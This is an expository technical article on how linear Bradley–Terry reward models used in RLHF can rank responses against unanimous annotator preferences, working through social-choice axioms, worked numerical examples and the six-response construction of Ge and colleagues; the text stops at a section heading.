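# How linear Bradley–Terry reward models reverse unanimous preferences

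## The linear Bradley–Terry reward model and the rule that unanimous preferences be respected

A reward model is a function that assigns a number, the reward, to each answer a language model might produce. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit the reward model to these choices so that the chosen answers mostly score higher than the rejected ones. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in two steps. Developers first fit the reward model, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a high expected reward without the model drifting too far from where it started. If the reward model scores a worse answer above a better one, the second step pushes the language model towards the worse answer.

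When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank response b above response a although every annotator prefers a to b. This can happen even with perfect data and perfect optimisation. Such a mistake is harder to excuse than one that arises because annotators disagree, since no single score can then match all their preferences.

### From text to a weighted sum

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a prediction of the next word. Remove the last layer and the list remains, as a description of the text. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) builds a reward model this way: the list supplies the features of a response, and the weights of a new last layer are the only thing left to learn. If response x has features x₁, …, x_d and the weights are θ₁, …, θ_d, the reward is

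r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

This is a linear reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model, representing each response as a fixed point in d-dimensional space and the weights as a direction in that space. The reward ranks responses by how far they lie along that direction.

The linear description is exact only while the features stay frozen, and in practice training often changes them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models based on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They put a one-output linear layer on top but also fine-tuned the network underneath it. The linear theory therefore idealises common practice, but it is useful because it is simple enough to solve.

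### The Bradley–Terry loss

Fitting needs a rule that connects scores to picks. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that x beats y with probability

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Maximum likelihood then chooses the weights that make the observed picks as probable as possible. The probability of all the picks together is a product; taking its logarithm and flipping the sign turns the task into minimising a sum over comparisons:

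loss = sum of ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. The loss is small when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and it grows roughly in proportion to the margin when the model ranks the pair incorrectly.

Suppose four annotators compare x with y, and three of them pick x. Let t = r(x) − r(y). The loss is 3 ln(1 + e^(−t)) + ln(1 + e^t), which is 2.77 at t = 0, 2.25 at t = 1.10 and 3.19 at t = 3. With only this pair to fit, the loss is smallest at t = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, where the predicted probability of picking x equals the observed share of three quarters. If all four had picked x, the loss would keep falling as t grew, so no finite t would minimize it.

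That last case needs care in the theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees an optimum. Ge and colleagues accept any ranking that comes from weights arbitrarily close to optimal. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that disagreement often removes the difficulty, because when annotators split on a pair, one term of the loss penalizes scoring x far above y and another penalizes the reverse. If the disputed pairs together cover every direction in feature space, the weights cannot grow without bound.

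### Who the annotators are, and what they can fairly demand

Maximum likelihood is well justified when all annotators judge the same true reward with some noise, because their disagreements are then errors that averaging removes. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argues that this justification fails for questions on which people hold different values, because there is no single true reward to estimate. An alternative from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, is to treat fitting the model as an election and check whether the outcome meets conditions that any fair election should meet.

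Annotators can also be written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle, such as "prefer the more honest response", as a voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked with a data set in which some comparisons were judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs containing a safe response and a harmful one that a user had tricked the chatbot into giving. The model fitted only to helpfulness scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the one fitted only to harmlessness for 3.7%, and the one fitted to both for 25.1%. Fitting a single score to both principles thus produced a compromise whose terms nobody had chosen.

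The weakest condition on a reward model that combines annotators' preferences is Pareto optimality, which requires that if every annotator prefers a to b, a gets a higher reward than b. Micha notes that every standard voting method satisfies it in the classical setting, where responses have no features. With a large crowd the condition may rarely apply, since some annotator will nearly always dissent. When three or four written principles take the place of annotators, unanimous pairs should be much more common, which is why Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters most there. For example, a response that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another ought to score higher. A reversal is a pair of responses that all the annotators rank one way and the fitted reward ranks the other way.

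Two assumptions simplify the analysis. The first is complete comparisons, which means that every annotator compares every pair of responses once. Real annotators see only a few pairs each, but as Ge and colleagues point out, this assumption makes a negative result stronger, because the fit fails even with all the information anyone could collect. The second is that annotators are linear, which means that some linear reward could produce each annotator's ranking. Linear annotators weigh the same features the reward model sees, but each with their own weights.

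### Avoidable and unavoidable reversals

If annotators' rankings don't come from linear rewards, a linear reward model may be unable to respect their unanimous preferences. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the simplest case, three responses with a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks responses with higher values first and a negative weight ranks them last, so the model cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings. If every annotator puts the middle response first, any nonzero weight reverses a unanimous preference by placing one of the outer responses above it, and a zero weight ties all three. No choice of loss function can fix this, because the features rule out the annotators' ranking.

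With more features, a linear reward model can produce more rankings, but it may still miss many. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways. If they are scattered in a plane, with two features each, the model can produce only twelve of these rankings, because a full turn of the weight vector changes the order of each of the six pairs twice. Ge and colleagues note that, in general, the number of reachable rankings grows at most like a power of the number of responses, with an exponent proportional to the number of features d, whereas the total number of rankings grows factorially.

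A reversal is avoidable if some linear reward respects every unanimous preference in the data. With linear annotators, all reversals are avoidable, because any one annotator's weights agree with that annotator on every pair, and therefore on every pair where all annotators agree. Averaging all the annotators' weights also works. If everyone prefers one option to another, it scores higher under each annotator's weights, so it also scores higher under the average. Any reversal is therefore due to how the model was fitted, not to the lack of a suitable linear reward.

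Linear annotators are sufficient for this but not necessary. On the line with features 0, 1 and 2, let one annotator rank the responses 1, 2, 0 from best to worst and another rank them 2, 0, 1. Neither ranking is linear, and the two agree only that 2 beats 0, which any positive weight respects. Ge and colleagues describe a linear program that can test a given data set. It searches for weights that give the preferred response in every unanimous pair a reward at least 1 higher than the other response's. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying the weights by a positive constant multiplies every difference in reward by the same constant.

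### The equation the fitted weights satisfy

Let w(x,y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y, and p(x,y) the share that the fitted model predicts. With complete comparisons, the loss per annotator for one pair is

w(x,y) ln(1 + e^(−t)) + w(y,x) ln(1 + e^t), where t = r(x) − r(y).

Its derivative with respect to t is p(x,y) − w(x,y). The loss falls as the lead grows if the model underrates x against y, and rises if the model overrates it. For a linear reward, t is the sum of each weight multiplied by the difference between the two responses on that feature. By the chain rule, the pair therefore contributes (p(x,y) − w(x,y)) × (x − y) to the gradient with respect to the weights, where x and y now stand for the lists of features. At the minimum these contributions cancel:

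sum over pairs of (w(x,y) − p(x,y)) × (x − y) = 0.

Now collect the terms by response. Whatever the model gets wrong about x against y, it gets wrong by the same amount in the other direction about y against x, so each pair splits into one term for x and one for y. The terms for x add up to its win surplus, s(x): the wins of x, counted as shares of annotators and summed over its opponents, minus the wins the model predicts for it. The condition becomes

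sum over responses of s(x) × (features of x) = 0.

This condition gives one equation per feature. A response's actual number of wins can differ from the number the model predicts, as long as these differences, multiplied by the responses' feature values, sum to zero for each feature. Because the loss is convex, any weights that satisfy the condition minimize the loss, which makes the condition a convenient way to check a claimed solution by hand.

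A small example shows errors that persist. Responses c, d and e have one feature, equal to 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Of ten annotators, five rank them e, d, c from best to worst, four rank them d, e, c, and one ranks them c, e, d. The share of annotators who prefer d to c is therefore 0.9, the share who prefer e to d is 0.6, and the share who prefer e to c is 0.9. With a weight of ln 3, the rewards of d and c differ by ln 3, as do those of e and d, so the model predicts a share of 0.75 for each pair. The rewards of e and c differ by 2 ln 3, which predicts 0.9.

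| Response | Feature | Observed wins | Predicted wins | Win surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| d | 1 | 1.3 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| e | 2 | 1.5 | 1.65 | −0.15 |

The weighted sum is 0 × (−0.15) + 1 × 0.30 + 2 × (−0.15) = 0, so ln 3 is the optimum. The model underrates d by 0.3 of a win and overrates both its neighbours. A single weight cannot correct this, since raising it would lift d against c but lower d further against e.

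### What changes when each response has its own score

An unrestricted reward may give each response any score. It fits the same framework if every response gets its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for the others. The equation for each feature then has only one term and becomes s(x) = 0, so every win surplus is zero. In the example, the linear fit gives scores of 0 for c, 1.10 for d and 2.20 for e. The unrestricted scores are about 0, 2.04 and 2.38, which puts d much closer to e.

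If r(y) is at least r(x), the model predicts that y does at least as well as x against every third response and in their direct comparison, so y has at least as many predicted wins. Because predicted wins equal observed wins, y also has at least as many observed wins. So a response with more wins must have a higher reward. Total wins are, up to scale, the Borda count, a voting rule under which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that unrestricted Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count, with or without their penalty, as long as an optimum exists. With the penalty, the difference between a response's observed and predicted wins is proportional to its reward instead of zero, which preserves the ranking. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty and counts wins as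 shares of voters.

Pareto optimality is easy to prove. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, and let c be any third response. Anyone who ranks b above c also ranks a above c, so a's share of wins against c is at least as large as b's. In the direct comparison, a wins every time. Summed over all opponents, a's share of wins therefore exceeds b's by at least 1, so a has the higher reward.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, had proved a similar result in a different way for a broad family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. Their result does not require complete comparisons. It assumes that a beats b more often than b beats a, and that a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other response. If the fitted model scored b above a, swapping their scores would make the data more probable, so the fit could not have been optimal.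 This shows only that a scores at least as high as b. The argument fails for a linear reward because the same weights produce every score, so two responses cannot swap scores while all the others stay fixed.

Noothigattu and colleagues include the condition on records because of a problem with a simpler demand, that a score at least as high as b whenever a has beaten b and b has never beaten a. In their example, a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once. The simpler demand would force all three scores to be equal, even though a beat b 100 times and the other two results occurred only once each.

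The unrestricted reward never reverses a unanimous preference, but it guarantees little beyond that. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% prefer c to d, 60% prefer c to e, and 90% prefer d to e. A majority prefers c to each rival, but the unrestricted reward ranks d first because d's shares of the vote in its two comparisons sum to 1.3, while c's sum to 1.2. Overruling a 60% majority is defensible given how strongly d beats e, but overruling everyone would be harder to defend.

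The same win counts show how badly a linear reward must misfit the data to reverse a unanimous preference. In a reversal under complete comparisons, a has at least one more observed win than b, while the model predicts at least as many wins for b as for a. The win surplus of a (its observed wins minus its predicted wins) must therefore exceed that of b by at least 1, more than twice the largest gap in the table above. Whether such surpluses are possible depends on the features. The surpluses must satisfy one equation for each of the d features, and they must also sum to zero, because each comparison adds exactly one win to both the observed and predicted totals. For three responses in a plane, not all on one line, this gives three independent equations in three unknowns, so every surplus is zero. The linear reward then behaves as an unrestricted one, and Hollender and Kraiczy likewise note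 that a linear reward can produce any differences among three such responses. A fourth response in the plane gives the surpluses one degree of freedom, and each further response adds another. Nasipuri and colleagues observe that responses far outnumber features in practice.

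## Three responses: reversals from a non-linear taste or from uneven comparisons

With complete comparisons, a linear reward cannot reverse a unanimous preference among three responses whose features do not lie on one line. A reversal among three responses therefore needs either features that lie on a line or annotators who each label only some of the pairs. Both kinds of reversal are easy to build, but the linear Bradley–Terry model may not be the cause. When the features lie on a line, there may be no linear reward that fits the annotators, and when annotators label only some of the pairs, even an unrestricted reward can reverse a unanimous preference.

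### A taste for medium length

Suppose length is the only feature, measured in hundreds of words beyond the shortest response. Response c has length 0, a has 1 and b has 2. Every annotator wants a length of about 1.2, so everyone ranks a first (0.2 off), b second (0.8 off) and c last (1.2 off). With a single weight w, the rewards are w for a, 2w for b and 0 for c. The loss per annotator is

ln(1 + e^w) + ln(1 + e^(−w)) + ln(1 + e^(−2w)),

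where the terms come from a over b, a over c and b over c, in that order. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At the minimum the derivative is zero:

σ(w) − σ(−w) − 2σ(−2w) = 0.

Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), this simplifies to σ(w) + σ(2w) = 3/2. The left side rises with w, so there is exactly one solution. Substituting x = e^(−w) gives 3x³ + x² + x − 1 = 0, whose positive root is about 0.469, so w ≈ 0.756. The rewards are 0.76 for a, 1.51 for b and 0 for c. The model gives b a 68% chance of beating a, though nobody prefers b to a.

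| Response | Feature | Observed wins | Predicted wins | Win surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The feature-weighted surpluses sum to 1 × 1.0 + 2 × (−0.5) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0, which confirms the optimum. The surplus of a exceeds that of b by 1.5, more than the gap of 1 that any reversal under complete comparisons requires.

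The weight is positive because the two comparisons against c outweigh the direct comparison between a and b. At w = 0, the model predicts an even split on every pair, so each comparison pushes the weight in proportion to the winner's length minus the loser's. That difference is −1 for a over b, +1 for a over c and +2 for b over c, so the total is +2 and the weight moves up. Without c, only the −1 would remain, and the weight would be negative, as it should be.

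The exact lengths hardly matter. The three differences always sum to twice the gap between a and c, so the weight is positive whenever a is longer than c, however little b exceeds a. The number of annotators doesn't matter either, since a thousand people with this ranking multiply the whole loss by a thousand and leave its minimum unchanged. Extra labels on the pair a and b do affect the fit, but they only change which preferences are reversed. With k labels on that pair for every one on each of the others, the push on the weight at zero is 3 − k. Once k exceeds 3, the weight turns negative, which correctly places a above b but places c above both, although everyone ranks c last.

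No weight on length avoids this reversal, because a's length lies between those of b and c. A positive weight reverses one unanimous preference and a negative weight reverses two, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives the least bad ranking a linear reward allows. A developer who saw this reversal should look at the features. Adding squared length as a second feature is enough here, because the reward 2.4 × length − length² gives 1.4 to a, 0.8 to b and 0 to c.

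### Rankings that no linear reward can produce

The middle response can never come first in the one-feature example of Nasipuri and colleagues or in the length example. A lemma in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) extends this to any number of features. Some linear score ranks a response strictly first if and only if its features are not a weighted average of the other responses' features, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The condition is necessary because if a response's features are such an average, its reward is the same weighted average of the other responses' rewards, so it cannot exceed all of them.

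Even when every response can come first under some linear reward, there may be rankings that no linear reward can produce. Take four letters described by two features, a formal greeting (0 or 1) and a formal sign-off (0 or 1). The letters are the corners of a square, so each can come first under some weights. Readers who like consistency prefer both matching letters, (0,0) and (1,1), to both mismatched ones, (1,0) and (0,1). Under any linear reward, the two matching letters have the same total reward as the two mismatched ones, so they cannot both score higher than both of the others. A linear reward cannot make the value of one feature depend on the other.

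Nasipuri and colleagues give a general certificate for such conflicts. For each preference the reward has to respect, subtract the features of the other response from those of the preferred one. If some non-negative weights, not all zero, make these differences sum to zero, no linear reward can respect all the preferences. Such a reward would have to be positive on each difference, and therefore on their weighted sum, but a linear function is zero at zero. If no such weights exist, some linear reward respects all the preferences. In the length example, the difference is −1 for a over b and +1 for a over c, so equal weights make them cancel.

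How many rankings survive depends on the number of features. Each pair of responses has a set of weights that ties it, and the ranking changes only when the weights cross one of these sets. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026) uses this to bound the number of reachable rankings. With N pairs and d features, the bound is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. One feature gives 2, however many responses there are. Two features and ten responses give at most 90 rankings out of 3,628,800. For five responses with three features the bound is 92 out of 120, which excludes relatively few. At the other end, Nasipuri and colleagues show that when the responses number at most one more than the features, and none of them is placed in a special way such as on a line through two others, every ranking is reachable. Unavoidable reversals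 are thus a problem of having too few features for the responses at hand.

When every annotator's ranking is linear, averaging their weights gives a linear reward that preserves every preference they all share, so no reversal of a unanimous preference is unavoidable. The same guarantee does not extend to majority preferences. Ge and colleagues give an example in which each annotator's ranking is linear and the majority preferences on the pairs form a consistent ranking, but no linear reward produces that ranking.

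### Different people label different pairs

Now drop the features altogether and let the reward give each response any score. Half the annotators rank a, b, c from best to worst, and the other half rank c, a, b. Everyone prefers a to b, while opinion on c is evenly divided. Real feedback, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out, covers only a sparse set of comparisons by a small subset of evaluators. So suppose each annotator labels a single pair, with these results:

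- a beats b in the only label on that pair;
- c beats a in 9 of 10 labels, nine from the half who rank c first and one from the other half;
- b beats c in 9 of 10 labels, this time with nine from the half who rank c last.

Every label is truthful. Fix the score of c at 0. If a and b swap names and every result is turned around, the data stay the same, so the fitted scores must be t for b and −t for a. An unrestricted reward matches each response's number of wins, now counted in labels. Response b won 9 labels, which gives

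10σ(t) + σ(2t) = 9.

The solution is t ≈ 1.42, so b scores +1.42 and a scores −1.42. Under the model, b beats a with 94% probability.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the loss equals a constant plus a sum of mismatches, one per pair, between the observed and predicted shares, each weighted by how often people compared that pair. If some set of scores matches every observed share, all the mismatches can be zero and the weights are irrelevant. The labels above form a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a, so no scores match them and the weights determine how the error is divided among the pairs. The fit gets the single label on a and b badly wrong and predicts 81% instead of 90% on each of the two pairs that have ten labels.

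More labels on a against b, all of them won by a, gradually repair the ranking:

| Labels on a against b | Score of b minus score of a | Predicted chance that b beats a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.84 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 72% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | −0.27 | 43% |

The harm comes from which annotators labelled which pair, and the unequal counts magnify it. If the counts stay at 1, 10 and 10 but the labels on c reflect the annotators as a whole, with five wins each way, a leads b by about 0.33. The result that unrestricted fitting follows the Borda count, as Halpern and colleagues state it, covers this case. It allows the two responses in a pair to come from any common distribution, so some responses can appear far more often than others, as long as the share of labels favouring each response in a pair matches that of the whole population. Counts of 1, 10 and 10 are what one would expect if c appeared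 ten times as often as a or b.

Collecting the same number of labels for every pair prevents a reversal with three responses but can fail with four. With three, b loses one win to a in their direct comparison and can gain at most one win on a through c. With a fourth response d, suppose half the annotators rank the responses a, b, c, d and half rank them c, d, a, b. Suppose also that the two groups again label the pairs unevenly, so that b wins nine tenths of its comparisons with each of c and d, while a wins one tenth. Adding the shares won against each opponent gives b 1.8 wins and a 1.2, including a's unanimous win over b. The unrestricted reward therefore ranks b above a.

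None of this contradicts the theorem of Noothigattu and colleagues, because its condition on records against third responses fails here. Response a won one label against c, while b won nine. They expect the condition to hold with high probability when each annotator answers many comparisons rather than labelling a single pair.

Such a data set would be unlikely if annotators were assigned to pairs at random. The chance that at least nine of ten labels favour c over a, and at least nine of ten favour b over c, would be about one in 8,700. But a company that sends each batch of pairs to a different team could produce such data routinely. With fewer labels, chance alone can easily cause a reversal. If there is one random label on c against a, one on b against c and none on a against b, the fit has a one in four chance of ranking b above a. In that case, though, the labels contain no evidence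 of the unanimous preference, so it is hard to fault any fitting method for missing it.

Noothigattu and colleagues published a related example with uneven counts, in which b outscores a although a wins their direct comparison by 3 labels to 2. Response a also beats c by 3 to 2, while b beats c by 10 to 1. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c. Ge and colleagues say that the earlier paper's results on majorities depend strongly on varying the number of comparisons, but the reversal in this example does not. If each pair has equal weight, a has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 wins and b has about 0.4 + 0.91 = 1.31, so b still scores higher. An unrestricted reward can therefore reverse a majority preference even with perfectly balanced data, but it can reverse a unanimous preference only if the labels misrepresent the annotators.

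### Why later cases assume linear annotators and complete comparisons

Each assumption removes only one of these explanations. The length example already has complete comparisons, so requiring them does not rule it out. The example with uneven labels is still possible when annotators are linear. If the three responses have two features that do not place them on a line, each group's ranking matches some linear reward. A linear reward fitted to those labels would still score b above a, because it could reproduce the unrestricted scores exactly. This reversal is avoidable, since either group's own weights put a above b, but the linear form of the reward does not cause it.

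Nasipuri and colleagues object to the assumption that annotators are linear because nobody can test it without collecting complete rankings, and because it limits each annotator to a small fraction of the possible orderings. They instead allow each response a small correction to its linear reward. Hollender and Kraiczy defend the assumption as a simplification motivated by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a language model encodes some high-level concepts approximately as directions in its feature space. They find the assumption more realistic for a few written principles than for a crowd of people.

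The objection is strongest against a guarantee, because a rule proved to respect linear annotators may fail real ones whose tastes resemble the preference for medium length. The two assumptions make a counterexample stronger, because they rule out a missing feature or a skewed sample as the cause of the reversal. Under both assumptions, the smallest example of a reversal has four responses.

All these causes can operate together in real data. Before attributing a reversal to the way Bradley–Terry fitting combines people's preferences, a developer would need to check whether any linear reward respects the unanimous preferences and whether the same mix of annotators labelled each pair.

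## Six responses and two groups of annotators: the construction of Ge and colleagues

Ge and colleagues published the first reversal with linear annotators and complete comparisons at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Their construction uses six responses, two features and two groups of annotators, and the reversal is avoidable.

The example belongs to a theorem that covers many losses besides Bradley–Terry. The loss on one comparison is ℓ(z), where z is the loser's reward minus the winner's. Bradley–Terry fitting uses ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^z). The theorem applies when ℓ is non-negative, falls below ℓ(0) somewhere, and is either strictly convex or convex and nowhere decreasing. Ge and colleagues prove that for every such loss there are responses and linear annotators for which the fitted linear reward violates Pareto optimality.

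Most commonly used losses qualify, including the exponential loss e^z and the hinge loss max(0, 1 + z), which is zero once the winner leads by at least 1. The squared loss (z + 1)², which is smallest when the winner leads by exactly 1, is not monotone but qualifies because it is strictly convex. The loss max(0, z) does not qualify because it never falls below its value at zero. Giving every response the same score therefore minimizes this loss, and a tie is compatible with any ranking.

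Ge and colleagues summarize this result in their conference slides by saying that "all reasonable" loss-based methods fail. The phrase fairly describes which losses the theorem covers, but the theorem is about existence. As Halpern and colleagues, four of whom worked on the original proof, word it, there exist a number of features, a set of responses and a population for which the rule fails. The theorem does not show how often real data look like that.

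### A core of three responses

The proof starts from three responses on which the annotators disagree completely:

c = (2, 1), d = (1, 1), b = (0, 0).

A share p of the annotators, more than half, rank the three core responses c, d, b from best to worst. The rest rank them b, d, c. The two groups disagree on every pair, so there is no unanimous preference to reverse yet. The core responses are included to determine the reward model's weights.

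Because the three points don't lie on one line, the Bradley–Terry fit matches each response's wins exactly. Response d wins p against b and 1 − p against c, which makes exactly one win in total, and this puts it halfway between the other two. Call the step between neighbours t. Response c has 2p wins, so

σ(t) + σ(2t) = 2p, where σ(t) is again the predicted share for a lead of t.

A convenient choice is t = ln 2. Then σ(t) = 2/3 and σ(2t) = 4/5, which add up to 22/15, so p = 11/15. With fifteen annotators, eleven rank c first and four rank b first. The rewards are exactly 2 ln 2 for c, ln 2 for d and 0 for b.

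Two equations determine the weights. Response d gives θ₁ + θ₂ = ln 2, and response c gives 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 ln 2. Subtracting the first from the second gives θ₁ = ln 2, so θ₂ = 0. The fitted reward does not depend on the second feature, and a later section explains why.

| Pair | Observed share | Predicted share | Residual | Difference in features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c over d | 11/15 | 2/3 | +1/15 | (1, 0) |
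| d over b | 11/15 | 2/3 | +1/15 | (1, 1) |
| c over b | 11/15 | 4/5 | −1/15 | (2, 1) |

The residuals, each multiplied by its difference in features, sum to (1 + 1 − 2, 0 + 1 − 1)/15 = (0, 0), so these weights are the optimum. Eleven fifteenths is only a convenient choice, because for any p between one half and one, the equation for t has a single positive solution and the weights are (t, 0).

### A near-copy of each response

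Now place a second response very close to each of the three. With ε a small positive number, let

c′ = (2 − ε, 1), d′ = (1 − ε, 1), a = (−ε, 2ε).

Response a is the near-copy of b. It lies slightly to the left of b and twice as far up.

Eleven annotators have weights (1, 1) and four have weights (−1, 0). The eleven give c, c′, d, d′, a and b the scores 3, 3 − ε, 2, 2 − ε, ε and 0, so they rank them in that order. The four give a a score of ε, b a score of 0 and the other responses negative scores, so they rank them a, b, d′, d, c′, c. All fifteen annotators prefer a to b, but the two groups disagree about every other pair.

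Under the core weights (ln 2, 0), however, a scores −ε ln 2 and b scores 0. If the fitted weights for all six responses stay near the core weights, the model reverses the only preference that everyone shares.

To see why they should, set ε to zero, so that each copy sits exactly on its original. Each of the three core comparisons now occurs four times, once for every combination of original and copy. The three comparisons between an original and its own copy are ties whatever the weights, and they contribute ln 2 each. So

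loss for six responses = 4 × (loss for the core) + 3 ln 2.

The best weights are therefore still (ln 2, 0).

Copying b alone would have added fewer responses, but it would have upset this balance. The comparisons of b with c and with d would count twice, and the comparison of c with d only once. For p = 11/15, the optimum would then move to about (0.53, 0.23). Copying all three responses avoids having to solve a second problem in the proof.

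### Why a small displacement cannot undo the reversal

At ε = 0 there is no reversal, because a and b are the same point. The proof has to show that a reversal appears as soon as ε is positive. The reward gap between a and b shrinks to zero with ε, so it isn't obvious that its sign stays the same when the weights change slightly.

The ranking of b above a survives as ε shrinks because the gap between the two responses gets smaller but keeps its direction. The difference a − b is ε × (−1, 2), so b scores above a exactly when 2θ₂ is less than θ₁. This condition describes the same half of the plane of possible weights for every positive ε, and the core weights (ln 2, 0) lie well inside it. The proof therefore only needs the optimal weights to change continuously with ε, so that they remain in that half when ε is small.

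This follows from two facts. The first is that the annotators' disagreements keep the weights bounded. Setting both weights to zero gives a loss of 15 ln 2 ≈ 10.4 per annotator, since there are fifteen pairs. At least four annotators in fifteen disagree with the model about c and d, whichever way it ranks them, so once |θ₁| exceeds about 39, that pair alone adds more than 10.4 to the loss per annotator. The pair d and b puts the same limit on |θ₁ + θ₂|. The search can therefore be limited to a bounded region that does not depend on ε.

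The second is Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result about how the solutions of an optimisation problem change when the problem changes. If the loss varies continuously with both the weights and ε, and the weights come from a fixed closed and bounded region, then any open set that contains all the optimal weights at ε = 0 also contains all the optimal weights when ε is small enough. Applying this to the open half-plane of weights where b beats a gives the reversal.

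### How small is small enough

Berge's theorem gives no number, but the Bradley–Terry case allows one. Start at the core weights and let ε grow slightly. The model predicts an even split between each response and its copy, whereas the annotators favour c over c′ and d over d′ by 11 to 4 and a over b unanimously. The residuals are 7/30, 7/30 and 1/2. Multiplied by the differences in features, they push the weights by

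ε × [7/30 × (1, 0) + 7/30 × (1, 0) + 1/2 × (−1, 2)] = ε × (−1/30, 1).

The effects of the displacement on the other twelve comparisons cancel to first order. The loss resists the push according to its curvature at the core weights, which is the matrix with rows (244, 122) and (122, 86), multiplied by 4/225. Dividing the push by this matrix gives the movement of the optimum:

θ ≈ (0.693 − 1.15ε, 2.29ε).

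The reward of a is then about ε × (−0.693 + 5.73ε). At ε = 0.05 this comes to −0.020, still below b. Minimising the full loss numerically at ε = 0.05 gives weights of about (0.629, 0.133) and these values:

| Response | Features | Score from the 11 | Score from the 4 | Fitted reward | Win surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 1.392 | +0.24 |
| c′ | (1.95, 1) | 2.95 | −1.95 | 1.360 | −0.18 |
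| d | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.762 | +0.16 |
| d′ | (0.95, 1) | 1.95 | −0.95 | 0.731 | −0.27 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.48 |
| a | (−0.05, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.018 | +0.54 |

The surplus of a exceeds that of b by 1.02, just over the minimum of 1 needed for any reversal under complete comparisons. In the other pairs too, the majority's favourite has a positive surplus and its copy a negative one, because the model scores the two almost equally and so divides their wins almost evenly between them.

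As ε grows, the unanimous pair gains influence, and the reversal disappears at about ε = 0.097. The first-order formula slightly overestimates this threshold, at 0.12. The reversal therefore occurs only if each copy's distance from its original is less than about a tenth of the distance between c and d.

At ε = 0.05, the best weights that score a at least as high as b raise the loss by about 0.004 per annotator, on a total of about 9.2. But the loss has no separate term for unanimity, only the ordinary terms for fifteen annotators on one short comparison, so minimizing it reverses their unanimous preference even though this lowers the loss just slightly.

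The example also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fitted reward to return the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. The majority ranks the six responses c, c′, d, d′, a, b, and the linear reward (1, 1) produces this ranking. The fitted reward returns the same ranking except that it places b above a.

### What the general proof has to do differently

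When the loss is unspecified, there is no equation to solve for t, and the optimum of the core may not be unique. Ge and colleagues therefore use bounds.

Let g(x) = pℓ(−x) + (1 − p)ℓ(x), which is the loss on one core pair when the majority's choice leads by x. The loss on the core is g(r(c) − r(d)) + g(r(c)) + g(r(d)), with the reward of b equal to zero. Because g is convex, moving d to the midpoint between c and b never increases the total. Every optimal reward for c must therefore minimise

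h(x) = 2g(x/2) + g(x).

The next step is to find a majority share p and a threshold w > 0 at which g is rising but h is falling. Since h is falling at w, c scores above w in every optimum. At an optimum, d cannot also score above w, because lowering both scores equally would then preserve the gap between them and reduce both of the other terms. So c scores strictly more than d. With these features θ₁ = r(c) − r(d), so the first weight is positive in every optimum.

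In the example with eleven annotators out of fifteen, g has its minimum at ln(11/4) ≈ 1.01 and h at 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, so any w between these two values works. The optimal rewards, 1.39 and 0.69, lie on either side of any such w, as they should.

With the hinge loss, the proof does not work for every majority p. At p = 0.6, the hinge loss on the core is minimized when c scores 1 and d has any score from 0 to 1. The weights (1, −1) are optimal, but so are (0, 1), which would correctly put a above b. When p exceeds two thirds, the only optimum is (1, 0). At p = 11/15, the hinge loss therefore gives the second feature zero weight, as the Bradley–Terry loss does, and small copies produce the same reversal.

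The theorem's conditions also allow a strictly convex loss such as (z − 1)², which is smallest when the losing response scores 1 higher than the winner, although nobody would choose it. Two responses, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a single annotator are then enough for a reversal, because minimising the loss ranks the loser above the winner.

### A slip in the printed proof

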